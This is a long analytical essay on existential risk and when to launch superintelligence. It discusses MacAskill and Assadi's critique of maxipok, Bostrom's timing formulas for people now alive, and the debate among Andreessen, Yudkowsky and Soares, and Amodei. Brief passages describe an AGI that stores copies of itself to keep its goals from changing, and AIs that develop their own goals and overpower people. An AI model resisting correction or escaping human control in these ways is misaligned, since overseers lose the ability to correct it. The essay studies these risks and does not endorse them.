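Maxipok would still be nearly always right if few futures lay between the extremes. Bostrom has suggested that the idea of existential risk is most useful to the extent that likely futures are either very good or very bad. MacAskill and Assadi turn this into a premise they call Dichotomy, which holds that almost all the probability lies near zero value or near some high value, and that nothing people do can lead to a future in between. On that premise, people who want a better future can do little except raise the chance of a high-value one.

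One defence of the premise is that all reasonably good civilisations eventually become excellent ones. Bostrom raises the possibility that many of them would approach "the optimal track" over time. MacAskill and Assadi compare this to a planet's gravity, which captures any object that comes close enough. Their counterexample is an immortal dictator who controls the whole world. He might discover what is morally best and not care, or make sure he never hears an argument that could change his mind. The value of the future would then depend on what he happened to want, and could be anything from terrible to wonderful.

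A more sophisticated version of the argument relies on wealth. Rich people soon have all the food and houses they want, but there is always more good to do, so even people who care only a little about doing good might spend nearly all of an astronomical fortune on it. MacAskill and Assadi object that some selfish desires never run out, such as wanting to own more galaxies, as a stamp collector wants more stamps. Others may spend their wealth on mistaken moral aims, such as building endless temples to a favoured god.

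Another defence is that value has a low ceiling. One example is a future in which a hundred billion happy and free people live at any time on an Earth where nature has recovered and war is over. Hardly anyone would exchange this for a 0.1 percent chance of something even better and a 99.9 percent chance of painless extinction. Perhaps, then, this future and any other decent one are already close to the best possible. A ceiling would also block Pascal's mugging, because the mugger could no longer promise a reward large enough to make up for its improbability.

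But the ceiling must be neither so high that most futures fall well short of it nor so low that we have nearly reached it already and a vast future would add little. MacAskill and Assadi also think that suffering has no corresponding floor, since a hell with ten times as many victims seems about ten times as bad. If so, bad futures can differ enormously in value, which contradicts Dichotomy. The worst possible future would then be more than 10<sup>22</sup> times as bad as the best is good. Even a minute chance of the worst would make human survival bad in expectation, which is much harder to accept than the failure of maxipok.

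The last defence is that the best use of matter and energy is so much better than any ordinary use that every other future is nearly worthless by comparison. The evidence about human experience is mixed. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, and in one survey more than half of the respondents rated their most intense experience as at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But perceived brightness and loudness grow much more slowly than the intensity of the light or sound, and pleasure may work the same way.

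MacAskill and Assadi suggest comparing two ten-year periods. In the first, every moment is as good as the best moments of your life. The second begins with three days of the best experience possible, and the rest is neither good nor bad. Three days is about a thousandth of ten years, so anyone who hesitates to choose the second period does not believe that the best possible experience is a thousand times better than the best they have known. Human imagination may be a poor guide here, and MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic.

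Even if the best use of the stars is a thousand times better than the rest, the future could have only part of its possible value, because different groups may divide the stars between them. If one group controls 30 percent of the stars and puts them to the best use, the future has about 30 percent of its possible value. Any percentage is possible, and people might influence it by affecting which groups have power when settlement begins. This is the strongest of the arguments, because it doesn't require anyone to know what the best use is. It is weaker if thousands of independent groups share space, since their differences would largely average out and nobody could shift the average much.

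Uncertainty about all these questions also counts against Dichotomy, because someone who is unsure whether futures cluster at the extremes has to allow for some that do not. A defender of Dichotomy could reply that theories on which the best futures are astronomically better should dominate the calculation, however unlikely they are, but MacAskill and Assadi point out that this leads back to fanaticism. A theory on which the best use is 100,000 times better than the rest would dominate one on which it is 1,000 times better, and a still more extreme theory would dominate both.

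### Bad lock-ins that already count as catastrophes

*Against Maxipok* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) summarised the argument for the Effective Altruism Forum. Owen Cotton-Barratt objected that it attacked something stronger than Bostrom's rule (*All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*). A rule of thumb cannot be false. People should judge it by how often it gives good advice compared with other rules, and one example in which it fails does not provide a better rule. MacAskill and Assadi do propose working on "grand challenges" instead, meaning events where people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least a thousandth. But estimating such a change is much harder than recognising that a plague might kill everyone.

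Cotton-Barratt also proposed a weaker form of Dichotomy. He finds it plausible that most lock-ins with predictably bad effects, whether they fix values, institutions or the distribution of power, would leave the future less than 10 percent as good as it could have been. Such lock-ins would be existential catastrophes under Bostrom's definition, so anyone following maxipok would try to prevent them. If the world government in the example destroyed 95 percent of the future's value rather than 5 percent, maxipok would be a reason to oppose it. Bostrom says in a note that a system able to monitor everyone on Earth would, without adequate safeguards, create an existential risk of permanent repression.

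With this reply, maxipok can account for the worst lock-ins but not moderate ones. A 20 percent chance of a lock-in that halves the value of the future reduces expected value by 10 percent, as much as a 10 percent chance of extinction does. If only a loss of 90 percent or more counts as drastic, people who follow maxipok will put all their effort into preventing extinction and none into preventing the lock-in. How often this is a mistake depends on how common such moderate outcomes are, and nobody has good evidence about that.

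There is a practical case for the simpler aim. Another participant in the forum discussion argued that rival powers such as the United States, China and Russia might agree not to end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values or institutions should become permanent. A reader of the newsletter edition of *Against Maxipok* complained that maxipok assumes people know how to reduce existential risk, when they don't know, for example, whether slowing artificial intelligence down is safer than pressing on in the hope of solving the safety problem first. This is a fair complaint about using maxipok to choose a policy, but trying to improve lock-ins requires even more knowledge of what will happen.

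### Postponing a permanent decision

Trajectory impact matters for pace only if the effects of what people do soon can last. History gives reasons to doubt that they can, since dictatorships fall and values change. MacAskill and Assadi nevertheless think a lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction, because of two unprecedented developments. One is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. A human ruler dies, and his successors may want something else, but a government could assign an AGI to enforce a constitution. The AGI could store copies of itself in many places and compare them to check that its goals had not changed.

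The other is the settlement of space. Distances between stars are so great that a group holding one star system might be able to defend it against a much stronger attacker. Whoever arrived first could then keep the system and their form of government indefinitely. Events before either development could also matter. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a dictator who is secure for only ten years. He uses that time to find ways of staying in power for another twenty, during which he acquires an AGI that keeps him in power permanently.

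Neither mechanism is certain to work. An AGI that keeps learning about the world might start to interpret its instructions differently, and over millions of years even rare accidents become likely. But a lock-in doesn't have to be perfect to affect the choice between speed and caution. If it lasted for a tenth of the future and lowered value by 10 percent during that time, the loss would still be 1 percent of the future's total value.

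If such a decision is coming, people have a reason to wait that does not depend on survival. Suppose a delay leaves the chance of catastrophe exactly as it was, but gives people time to discuss what they want or to spread power more widely, and so makes a successful future better by a fraction g. With h as the yearly loss from waiting, the longest delay worth accepting is

d < ln(1 + g) / h.

This is the earlier formula applied to making the future better instead of safer. Making the future 1 percent better justifies as long a wait as raising the chance of success from 99 to 100 percent, which is up to about ten years if the background risk is 0.1 percent a year. Maxipok would not justify such a delay, because waiting does not raise the chance of an OK outcome.

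Bostrom gives a related reason for patience. He imagines a perfectly reliable genie who will grant humanity any future it asks for. Even if everyone agreed on the wish, they could discover too late that the future they had thought best was badly flawed. Our present ideas about value may well be confused, so he thinks it very important to preserve the ability to recognise a mistake and change direction. A generation confident in its values will see less need to wait, although past generations were often confident in values that most people now reject.

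Waiting will not necessarily improve the decision. If powerful democracies are becoming less free, a later lock-in could be worse than an earlier one, and MacAskill and Assadi accept that bringing a decision forward might sometimes be better. Suppose ten more years of discussion would make a good future 1 percent better, but would also add three percentage points to the chance of a permanent dictatorship that halved its value. The added danger would lower the future's expected value by about 1.5 percent, so waiting would do more harm than good. Enforcing a delay may also be dangerous, because an authority strong enough to stop every laboratory in the world might be able to make itself permanent.

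People can sometimes avoid the choice by making the decision reversible. MacAskill and Assadi propose that major treaties on space or on the rights of digital minds should lapse unless governments renew them, and that nations should temporarily ban claims to territory beyond Earth. A treaty that expires after twenty years can take effect now without binding people in the distant future. Reversibility is harder to arrange for an AGI that protects its own goals, so they also list international agreements on AI, including limits on computing power, as ways to allow more time to deliberate before anyone builds one.

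## 2003 to 2026: when only living people count, the same hope favours speed

The case for a long wait depends mostly on counting people who are not yet born. Anyone alive today who dies during the wait misses everything that comes after it. If only people alive today count, a year of delay is therefore a far greater loss, and the hope of a posthuman life can become a reason to hurry.

### Living long enough to benefit

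In the second half of *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom himself asked what a utilitarian with a person-affecting view should do. He first supposed that nobody now alive has any real chance of seeing space settled. Extinction would then take an average of 40 years from each of about six billion people. He called this a large disaster, but roughly comparable with poverty, hunger and disease. He concluded that such a utilitarian should consider reducing existential risk very important, but not automatically more important than tackling those other problems.

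The answer changes if some living people might survive until the posthuman future arrives, perhaps because ageing becomes reversible. Bostrom argued only that, given the poor record of technological forecasts, nobody should confidently put the chance of this below about 1 percent. A 1 percent chance of living for a billion years is worth ten million years in expectation, or 250,000 times the 40 years in the first calculation.

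That figure assumes extra years and resources stay worth having. Bill Gates does not seem much happier than many people with far less money, and the later part of a billion years might similarly add little. Bostrom answered that future technology might offer new ways to turn resources into well-being, such as larger minds, and that nobody has shown the benefit must drop off sharply.

Anyone who accepts this has to fear both a catastrophe that destroys the posthuman future and dying of old age before reaching it. Bostrom concluded that a total utilitarian should always choose safety when it conflicts with speed, while a person-affecting utilitarian has to balance the two dangers, but he did not work out where the balance lies. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) ends by calling the reduction of existential risk our principal moral priority, "at least from an impersonal and secular perspective",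 which leaves room for a different answer from other perspectives.

### Why longer life justifies more risk than greater wealth

The economist Charles Jones studied a related choice in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In his model, as Bostrom describes it in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), a utilitarian planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. How long the planner should run it depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer.

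A simpler gamble with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a year of life is worth 10 units today, and a risky AI would make everyone rich enough to raise this to 15. The gamble is worthwhile if the risk of extinction is below a third, because a two-thirds chance of 15 is worth 10. If people soon tire of extra consumption, so that a year of great wealth is worth only 11, the limit falls to 9 percent.

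If the AI also doubles how long people live, the limit rises to about 55 percent, even with each year worth only 11. Jones likewise found that the planner should tolerate much more risk if AI lowers mortality. The hope of long life, the distinctively transhumanist part, is therefore a much stronger reason to gamble than the hope of riches.

### Surgery for a fatal disease

In his 2026 paper, Bostrom tried to work out the balance he had left open in 2003. Yudkowsky and Soares had argued that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Bostrom answered that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody builds it, since 170,000 people die every day and the rest of us will die within decades. Other writers had compared building superintelligence to playing Russian roulette, but he preferred to compare it to surgery on a patient with severe heart disease, who may die during the operation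 but will die of the disease without it.

His first model compares launching superintelligence at once with never launching it. The average person now alive has about 40 years left. If superintelligence led to treatments that kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, the yearly chance of death would stay at about 0.07 percent, which gives a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years. Let x be the chance that the launch kills everybody immediately. Launching increases life expectancy if

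(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever x is below about 97 percent.

The limit on acceptable risk rises with the number of years people hope to gain. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would fall to 33 percent, and if it added none, no risk would be worth taking. In the example of the woman with the prize, a more valuable prize did not justify more risk, because she already owned it and could only lose it. People now alive have about 40 years left each, and in this model they can get more only through the launch.

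However, the 97 percent threshold applies only to a choice between going ahead now and never going ahead. A patient who hears that half of all such operations end in death could also wait, so he should ask whether the surgeon will be any better next year before he decides.

### Eight months or 29 years

Bostrom therefore added safety research to the model. Let

- p be the transition risk if people launch superintelligence today,
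- r be the rate at which safety research reduces that risk,
- m<sub>0</sub> be a person's yearly chance of dying before the launch, which he sets at 1/40, or 2.5 percent,
- m<sub>1</sub> be the yearly chance of dying after a successful launch, which he sets at 1/1,400, or 0.07 percent.

The launch time that gives living people the longest expected lives is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m<sub>0</sub> + r) / (m<sub>0</sub> − m<sub>1</sub>)].

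If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, people should launch at once.

Take a starting risk of 20 percent that falls by a tenth every year, so that r is 0.1054. The best wait is

t = (1/0.1054) × ln(0.20 × 0.1304 / 0.0243) = 0.67 years,

or about eight months. The transition risk at launch is then still 18.6 percent.

The earlier model that counted humanity's whole future had the same starting risk and the same rate of safety progress, and its best wait was 29 years. Bostrom's formula also gives 29 years if m<sub>0</sub> is 0.1 percent, the background risk in that model, and m<sub>1</sub> is zero. The whole-future and living-people answers therefore differ because of how much each year of waiting loses. The yearly loss is about 0.1 percent when all future people count, because an ordinary death takes almost nothing from the total. It is about 25 times as large when only living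 people count, because each death then loses a share of the benefit.

Over the first year, research lowers the transition risk by two percentage points, but ordinary deaths offset nearly all of that gain for living people.

Someone who cares only about living people would dislike the 29-year wait, because half of them die by then in the model. Their expected years of life fall from 1,121 each if the launch comes after eight months to only about 692. Someone who cares about humanity's survival would dislike the eight-month wait just as much, because it gives humanity an 81 percent chance of surviving, compared with 96 percent after 29 years.

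The formula gives very different waits for other risks and other rates of progress:

| Starting risk | Safety improves 1% a year | Safety improves 10% a year | Safety improves 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | launch at once | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | launch at once | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |

At a starting risk of 50 percent, the longest wait is in the middle column. If research is very slow, waiting adds little safety while people die, and if it is very fast, people can soon stop waiting. Bostrom found the same pattern across a wider range of cases. He concluded that living people should rarely wait more than a few years unless the starting risk is very high.

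The short waits depend heavily on an assumption about when people die. A yearly death rate of 2.5 percent gives an average of 40 more years of life, but it implies that 200 million of the world's eight billion people would die in the first year. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people actually die in a year, or less than 0.8 percent, because most people alive today will die decades from now. If m<sub>0</sub> is 0.78 percent, the best wait in the worked example rises from eight months to 11 years. That is somewhat too long, since today's population will die faster as it ages, but people who want to maximise the years lived by everyone now alive should probably wait closer to a decade than to eight months.

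### Impatience, better lives and fear of loss

A discount rate shortens the best wait in the model that counts humanity's whole future, but lengthens it in Bostrom's model of longer life. If people give 3 percent less weight to each later year, the best wait in the worked example rises from eight months to 2.6 years. Most of the possible gain is in years of life centuries away, which discounting makes nearly worthless, while the next few decades, which a bad launch would take away, keep most of their value.

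This reverses if life after the launch is also much better than life now, because an impatient person then wants the better life soon. If each year after the launch is worth twice as much as a year now, the best wait is zero at a 3 percent discount rate, compared with about six months without discounting.

A better future can justify only so much haste. Bostrom shows that however good life after the launch might be, people should launch at once only if the transition risk is below a certain level, which is 19 percent in the worked example without discounting. With a risk of 20 percent, even an infinitely good future would shorten the best wait only from eight months to about five. Once the future is much better than present life, all that matters is the chance of reaching it, so the prospect of a life 10,000 times better than ours gives people hardly more reason to rush than one ten times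 better.

These calculations treat 1,400 years as 35 times as valuable as 40 years. But few people would stake their lives on a coin toss for a chance to double the years they have left. Bostrom therefore also used a curve from health economics on which doubling the length of a life makes it only about 1.7 times as valuable. In the version with discounting and a doubled quality of life, using this curve raises the best wait from zero to about a year. He found that even substantial risk aversion does not change the general picture.

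### Who gains from an early launch

People's interests in the timing of a launch conflict, which the average obscures. Suppose again that the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth a year. By Bostrom's first timing formula, someone with an expected ten years left should want an immediate launch, and would still want one if the risk were 48 percent. Someone with an expected 70 years left should prefer to wait more than five years. A real child could wait even longer, because children very rarely die in the next few years. People who are poor or miserable also have less to lose and more to gain than people who are comfortable.

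On a prioritarian view, a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off. Bostrom thinks this favours an earlier launch, because the old and the sick cannot wait for better odds. He points out that people in poor countries also have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries, even though their populations are younger.

Giving priority to the young, on the grounds that a person who reaches 70 has had a full life, would make the best launch date considerably later. Bostrom rejects this view because he suspects that people who hold it confuse age with the frailty and loneliness that now come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that very old people value their lives, but not that they would accept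 a danger to their grandchildren to prolong them. Bostrom thinks this concern for the young roughly cancels out, since young people also want their parents and grandparents to live.

### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Bostrom divides the wait for superintelligence into two phases. The first lasts until someone has an AGI that is ready to deploy, and the second is a deliberate pause between that moment and full deployment. He expects safety research to go faster at the start of the second phase, because researchers can examine the actual system and use it in their work. He expects progress to slow later, once they have solved the easier problems.

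In his scenarios, the risk at first falls at a rate of 70 percent a year, then 25 percent, and finally 2 percent. Suppose the risk is 20 percent when AGI arrives. Three months at the fastest rate would reduce it to about 15 percent, and a year at the next rate would reduce it to 11 percent. If the rate then drops to 5 percent a year, another year would remove only about half a percentage point of risk, while the ordinary deaths during that year would be as bad as adding about two points. The best pause in this example is therefore about 15 months.

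Bostrom finds that it can be best to build AGI quickly and spend some of the time saved on a pause before launch, because a month of research is worth more after AGI exists than before. He sums up this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one of his scenarios, AGI would normally take five years, but the best launch date can be only 1.3 years from the start.

This advice depends on his guess about when safety research works best. If researchers need years of theory before they can understand a finished system, people who hurried through the first phase would reach the pause unprepared. They also should not hurry unless they are sure they will be able to pause.

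Tests can help people decide how long the pause should last. Bostrom imagines a test that a system fails with a probability equal to its current chance of causing catastrophe. If a new system is equally likely to carry a risk of 5 percent or 80 percent, passing one test raises the chance that it is the safer kind from 50 to 83 percent. The same test barely distinguishes a risk of 10 percent from one of 20, because both kinds of system usually pass. Bostrom concludes that people should decide in advance how to respond to evidence rather than fix a launch date. He notes that this helps only if those in charge are willing to hold back when a system fails.

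The death rate might also change. Systems that fall just short of AGI could make it easier to build biological weapons or start wars, which would make waiting more dangerous. A treatment for ageing that didn't need superintelligence would make waiting much safer. Bostrom thinks that if people became confident that ageing would slow by 90 percent within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years, because most of them would expect to still be alive then.

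Critics in the online discussion of the paper thought Bostrom should have estimated how likely a treatment for ageing is. They have a point, because he models the pace of AI safety research in detail but only asks what would follow if medicine succeeded. Some also complained that he ignored freezing and preserving the dead, which might let people who die during a long wait still benefit. Bostrom agreed that progress in either field would make it best to wait longer, but replied that progress on ageing had been slow and that hardly anyone chooses to have their body preserved, even though present methods may already work.

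### How a pause can go wrong

In the models, a single person can choose the launch date. In practice somebody has to organise a pause, and Bostrom lists many ways the attempt could do harm. If a pause comes too early, people may decide that it was pointless and refuse another when they need one. If campaigners fail to get a pause and no catastrophe follows, the public may stop listening to them. A badly written law could add paperwork for engineers without making anything safer.

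Other problems arise because not everyone will stop. Developers may move to countries with fewer scruples or work in secret, and governments that exempt their armed forces may shift research towards weapons. Countries that suspect one another of cheating may come into conflict. Computers and algorithms may also keep improving during the pause, so that when it ends, developers could leap to far more powerful systems before society has had time to get used to weaker ones.

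A pause that everyone obeys may need an authority powerful enough to become totalitarian, and it may never end. The people who control the launch may put it off every day, like a swimmer hesitating at the edge of cold water. They are seldom very old or very sick, so they may always prefer a few more decades of safety.

How serious these problems are depends on who pauses. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use its lead to take extra precautions. Such a pause needs no new authority and ends automatically when a rival catches up. But he judged in early 2026 that the leaders were only months ahead, if anyone was ahead at all. If two countries are level, he suggests that both could suspend large training runs for a fixed time and let inspectors check that their biggest computing centres are idle. A worldwide ban could last much longer, but he thinks it would carry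 the greatest danger of becoming permanent.

Bostrom gives no probabilities for any of this, so the list cannot show that a pause would do more harm than good. He accepts that even a failed campaign might have benefits, such as more money for safety research. He also says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

### Whether living people would want the operation

Olle Häggström, who regards Bostrom as one of the main influences on his thinking about AI, found the paper reckless. In *Full speed ahead!*, he calls its restriction to living people "a kind of deniability clause". If anyone objects to the conclusions, he argues, Bostrom can say that he was merely working out what one perspective implies. Häggström thinks a researcher is also responsible for what he chooses to publish now and what he postpones, perhaps forever.

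Bostrom leaves the analysis from an impersonal perspective for future work, and in a note to the online version he added that he might never do it. The version in circulation is still numbered 1.0. In the discussion he said that the person-affecting stance was not the view he would endorse all things considered, but that it might be part of a more plausible one. He also pointed out that his earlier papers had mostly examined only the impersonal perspective, which is even further from how governments make decisions. That is a fair reply to the charge that working out one view's consequences is wrong in itself.

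Several commenters feared that people would remember the comparison to surgery but forget that the argument counts only living people. Marginal Revolution's February 2026 blog post, *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, quotes the abstract, which mentions the person-affecting stance in its second sentence, although a newcomer may not realise how much depends on that phrase.

Surgeons get their patients' consent first, which is a deeper problem for the surgery comparison. Häggström wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone launches superintelligence, and he criticizes Bostrom for not discussing consent. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1 percent risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the chance of living to 1,000. If he is right, launching at an 18.6 percent risk would impose the operation on people who would refuse it.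 Bostrom's own results make consent more important, because they imply that the old and the young should want different launch dates, and an 80-year-old who chose the operation would also be choosing it for every child in the world.

Another objection is that living people care about more than their own years of life, since many want humanity to continue after they are gone. One critic noted that governments plan for decades of climate change and try to keep nuclear waste safe for centuries. Bostrom replied that governments spend much less on such things than on benefits for their present citizens. Both can be right, since a person may do little for people born in 500 years and still be horrified at the idea that there will be none.

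Even a modest concern for future generations changes the result a great deal. One commenter modified Bostrom's first timing model by supposing that living people would give up 10 percent of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. In the worked example, that sacrifice extends the acceptable wait from eight months to almost 11 years and reduces the transition risk at launch from 18.6 to about 6 percent. The effect is large because delays around the best date reduce life expectancy very little at first. Launching after ten years instead of eight months still leaves an expected life of more than 1,000 years. The model therefore recommends a very short wait only if people place almost no value on humanity's survival beyond its benefit to themselves.

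### The gamble and the massacre

In a footnote, Bostrom writes that the risk of catastrophe can also stand for the share of the population expected to die at the launch. A commenter used this reading to object to the 97 percent figure, with the example of a launch that is certain to kill 97 percent of people and give the other 3 percent a life of 1,400 years. Almost everyone would call this a massacre, but the first model favours it because the average comes to 42 years, slightly more than the 40 that people have now.

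Bostrom answered that the model shows only that launching would raise life expectancy, not that such a risk is acceptable. It leaves out fairness and risk aversion, though his later models include some of these considerations. He added that deliberately killing people may differ morally from allowing technology to advance, even when the numbers are the same. A massacre is also more unequal, because it leaves a few people with everything and the rest with nothing, whereas everyone in the gamble shares the same fate.

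The critic replied that the gamble is worse than the massacre for anyone who cares at all about future generations, because the 3 percent who survived the massacre could have children and rebuild, while a failed gamble would leave nobody. Parfit had drawn much the same contrast for nuclear war. A model that counts only the years of people now alive leaves out this difference, whether the risk is 97 percent or one of the lower figures in Bostrom's later models.

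Other commenters thought that a successful launch might not be so good, because only the rich might get the treatments. If one person in ten lived for 1,400 years and the others got their usual 40, the average would be 176 years, and the best wait in the worked example would rise from eight months to nearly three years. Some feared that a few powerful people would use superintelligence to keep everyone else in permanent servitude. A launch that leaves people alive but wishing they were dead counts as a success in Bostrom's models, which assume that life after the launch has positive value. If such outcomes are at all likely, there is more reason to wait than any of his figures suggest.

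### Rejecting the case for future people

One defender of the paper wanted to go further. He argued that Bostrom had said what many people concerned about AI avoid saying, that a pause would lead to the deaths of people now living, including their own parents. In his view, a government that forcibly stops companies from developing a cure harms the patients who die without it, just as a gunman who stops a surgeon from operating harms the patient. Another participant answered that the disease kills those patients, and that failing to rescue people is not the same as harming them. On either view, the deaths still count against waiting.

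The defender mainly objected to the claim that 10<sup>23</sup> or more potential people outweigh everyone alive. He thinks no theory that treats eight billion living people as negligible is worth taking seriously, and he would reject such a theory even if AI were more dangerous than he believes. He admitted that his case for accelerating AI still depends largely on the risk being low.

Rejecting the astronomical numbers does not by itself make haste a good idea. If the risk is 50 percent and falls by a tenth every year, then under Bostrom's formula people who care only about those now alive should wait more than nine years, and considerably longer at today's real death rate. Anyone defending an immediate launch has to show that the risk is already small or that waiting would hardly reduce it.

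## 2014 to 2026: what people who shared the hope did about AI

Since 2023, several people who expect AI to bring a splendid future have said publicly what they think should happen next. Some want to speed up AI development, some want to stop it, and others build AI while warning about it. They disagree about how dangerous AI is, whether anyone can stop it, and how much a careful builder can do to make it safe.

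### Lives lost to slower AI

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued for haste in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). He believes AI can prevent many common causes of death, from car crashes to pandemics, so slowing it down "will cost lives". If people die because someone prevented the existence of an AI that could have saved them, he calls their deaths "a form of murder".

Andreessen also values future people, and thinks the world's population could grow to 50 billion, then far beyond that as people settle other planets. Bostrom had a similar hope and concluded from it that safety should come first. But Andreessen lists "existential risk", along with "sustainability" and "tech ethics", among the names of a campaign that he says has demoralised society for sixty years.

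He dismisses the danger for general reasons. He holds that more technology can solve any material problem, that people will always be the masters of technology, and that change happens only at the margin, which rules out both utopia and apocalypse. He also blames the precautionary principle, roughly the rule that people should hold back a technology until they know it is safe, for stopping the spread of nuclear power. That is a fair example of how caution can do lasting harm. But engineers can learn from a reactor accident and build a better reactor, while Bostrom was worried about accidents that leave nobody to learn from them. Confidence in technology as a whole doesn't show that AI can't cause an accident of that kind.

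Fortune (2023) replied to the manifesto by asking about the lives that AI might end. Road crashes kill about 1.2 million people a year, or one in 6,700 of those alive. Suppose getting AI a year earlier would prevent a year of these deaths. If the hurry also raised the chance of AI killing everyone by more than one in 6,700, it would, on average, kill more people than it saved.

Fortune also doubted that anyone seriously wanted to slow down AI in science and medicine. If a pause applied only to superintelligence, the only lives lost to it would be those that nothing less powerful could save.

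Mindplex's *Sorry Mr. Yudkowsky, we'll build it and everything will be fine* calls going ahead with AI "our cosmic destiny and duty". Its writer expects something smarter to replace humanity eventually and thinks of these successors as grandchildren who will do wonderful things among the stars. On this view, human extinction would be a smaller loss, but only if the successors are worth caring about, which the young Yudkowsky also assumed.

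The same writer accepts that AI might suddenly kill everyone, but points out that a random shooter might kill any of us tomorrow and we still go out. In most places, the chance of being killed that way on a given day is well below one in a million. If AI has even a one in a thousand chance of killing everyone, that danger is more than a thousand times as likely, and it threatens everyone at once.

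### A halt now and superintelligence later

Yudkowsky once wanted to reach the Singularity as fast as possible, but in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Soares call for an immediate halt to the development of superintelligence. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute. They expect sufficiently smart AIs to develop goals of their own that bring them into conflict with people, and they expect people to lose. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), they consider loss of control the default outcome of building superhuman AI.

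MIRI still wants humanity to build superintelligence once people know how to do so safely. Its 2024 communications strategy states that never building smarter-than-human systems would be tragic and would waste a great deal of potential. MIRI is therefore asking for a delay, though possibly a very long one.

The book's central warning is about the survival of everyone on Earth, and the case for a halt can be made without counting anyone not yet born. If the risk starts at 95 percent and research reduces it by a tenth each year, Bostrom's formula for people now alive gives an optimal wait of about 15 years, even with his exaggerated death rate. Counting future generations would justify a longer wait.

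Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* claims that Yudkowsky and Soares are not opposed to building superintelligence and do not care whether our species goes extinct. MIRI's statement supports the first claim if "not opposed" means not opposed in principle. The second claim doesn't follow, because a person can hope that our descendants will choose to become something other than *Homo sapiens* and still be horrified by the idea of a machine killing eight billion people.

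Truthdig also objects that stopping the AI companies might require military action that risks a nuclear war with billions of deaths. Whether that risk is worth taking depends largely on how likely someone thinks it is that AI will cause extinction. If enforcing a ban carried a 10 percent risk of a war that killed four billion people, the expected loss would be 400 million lives. A 95 percent chance of extinction means an expected loss of 7.6 billion, so someone who believed that figure would accept the risk of war. At a 1 percent chance, the expected loss among living people is 80 million, and the ban would be the greater danger to them.

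People who worry about AI also disagree about how to persuade others. Astral Codex Ten's review of the book contrasts MIRI with "incrementalists", who think a moderate tone keeps them on good terms with universities, companies and governments. MIRI thinks the public is tired of careful messages and might respond to someone who states the case plainly. The reviewer notes that each side believes what it says and also thinks saying it is good publicity.

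### Building AI and dwelling on its dangers

Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. He started out as a biologist and moved to AI in 2014 because he thought it would become the best way to find treatments for major diseases. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) he predicts that powerful AI could fit the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten years. He expects the results to include treatments for nearly all infectious diseases, the end of most cancer, and a human lifespan of about 150 years. He suggests that medicine might by then be improving fast enough for most people now alive to live as long as they want.

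The benefits he describes are mostly for people alive today and their children, and include less poverty and better mental health as well as cures. He deliberately leaves out uploaded minds and space travel. He thinks uploading is almost certainly possible in principle, but expects it to take longer than the period he covers.

Amodei concentrates on the risks of AI, partly because he sees them as "the only thing standing between us" and a fundamentally positive future. He also expects market forces to deliver many of the benefits whatever he does, whereas people's choices can greatly change the risks. There is still a reason to hurry, because people die while they wait for the cures.

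Unlike Bostrom's argument, this one doesn't depend on how many people will ever live. It would hold even if only a cure for one disease were at stake, as long as the cure was coming anyway and could still be lost. But it supports working on safety and gives little guidance on whether to slow down.

He gives three other reasons for talking about risks more than benefits. An AI company that praises AI sounds like a propagandist, the science-fiction tone puts most people off, and he dislikes leaders who talk like prophets leading their people to salvation. He still thinks it is worth describing a good future, because fear alone will not make people put aside their quarrels.

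### "It will be built anyway"

Anthropic builds some of the most capable AI systems in the world, although a developer that puts safety first might be expected to avoid a dangerous technology. In the constitution it publishes for Claude, Anthropic calls building them a calculated bet that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than developers who care less about safety.

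This step can turn a reason for caution into a reason for haste. The more someone values the future, the more they will want the right people to build the technology that could destroy it, and those people have to keep up with everyone else. Yudkowsky made a similar argument for haste in 1999, when he wanted AI to arrive before a war fought with nanotechnology.

The step needs several premises besides the value of the future, including that somebody will build powerful AI whatever careful people do. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei describes humanity as entering a rite of passage that is "both turbulent and inevitable". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". But whether a halt is feasible depends partly on what leading developers and governments do. Amodei also wants laws that limit how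 fast AI systems can improve themselves, and a government able to enforce such a limit might also be able to enforce a halt.

Another premise is that careful people can make the technology much safer. Amodei thinks the danger depends on how developers train their systems, whether they can see what is going on inside them, and whether they will hold one back when something looks wrong. He rejects the picture of AI as a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that care can make this difference in their title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. If they are right, having careful people build superintelligence first gains nothing. This is probably the deepest disagreement between the two sides, and sharing the same hopes for the future would not narrow it.

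The careful developer also has to stay careful while competing, and must not make the race much more dangerous by joining it. Amodei admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field". He says that Anthropic has made many mistakes, but has at many points given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. He also says that other companies copy its good practices. When one of these practices leads someone to join Anthropic, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which he says then become much more interested in it. He calls this a "Race to the Top", and insists that it does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

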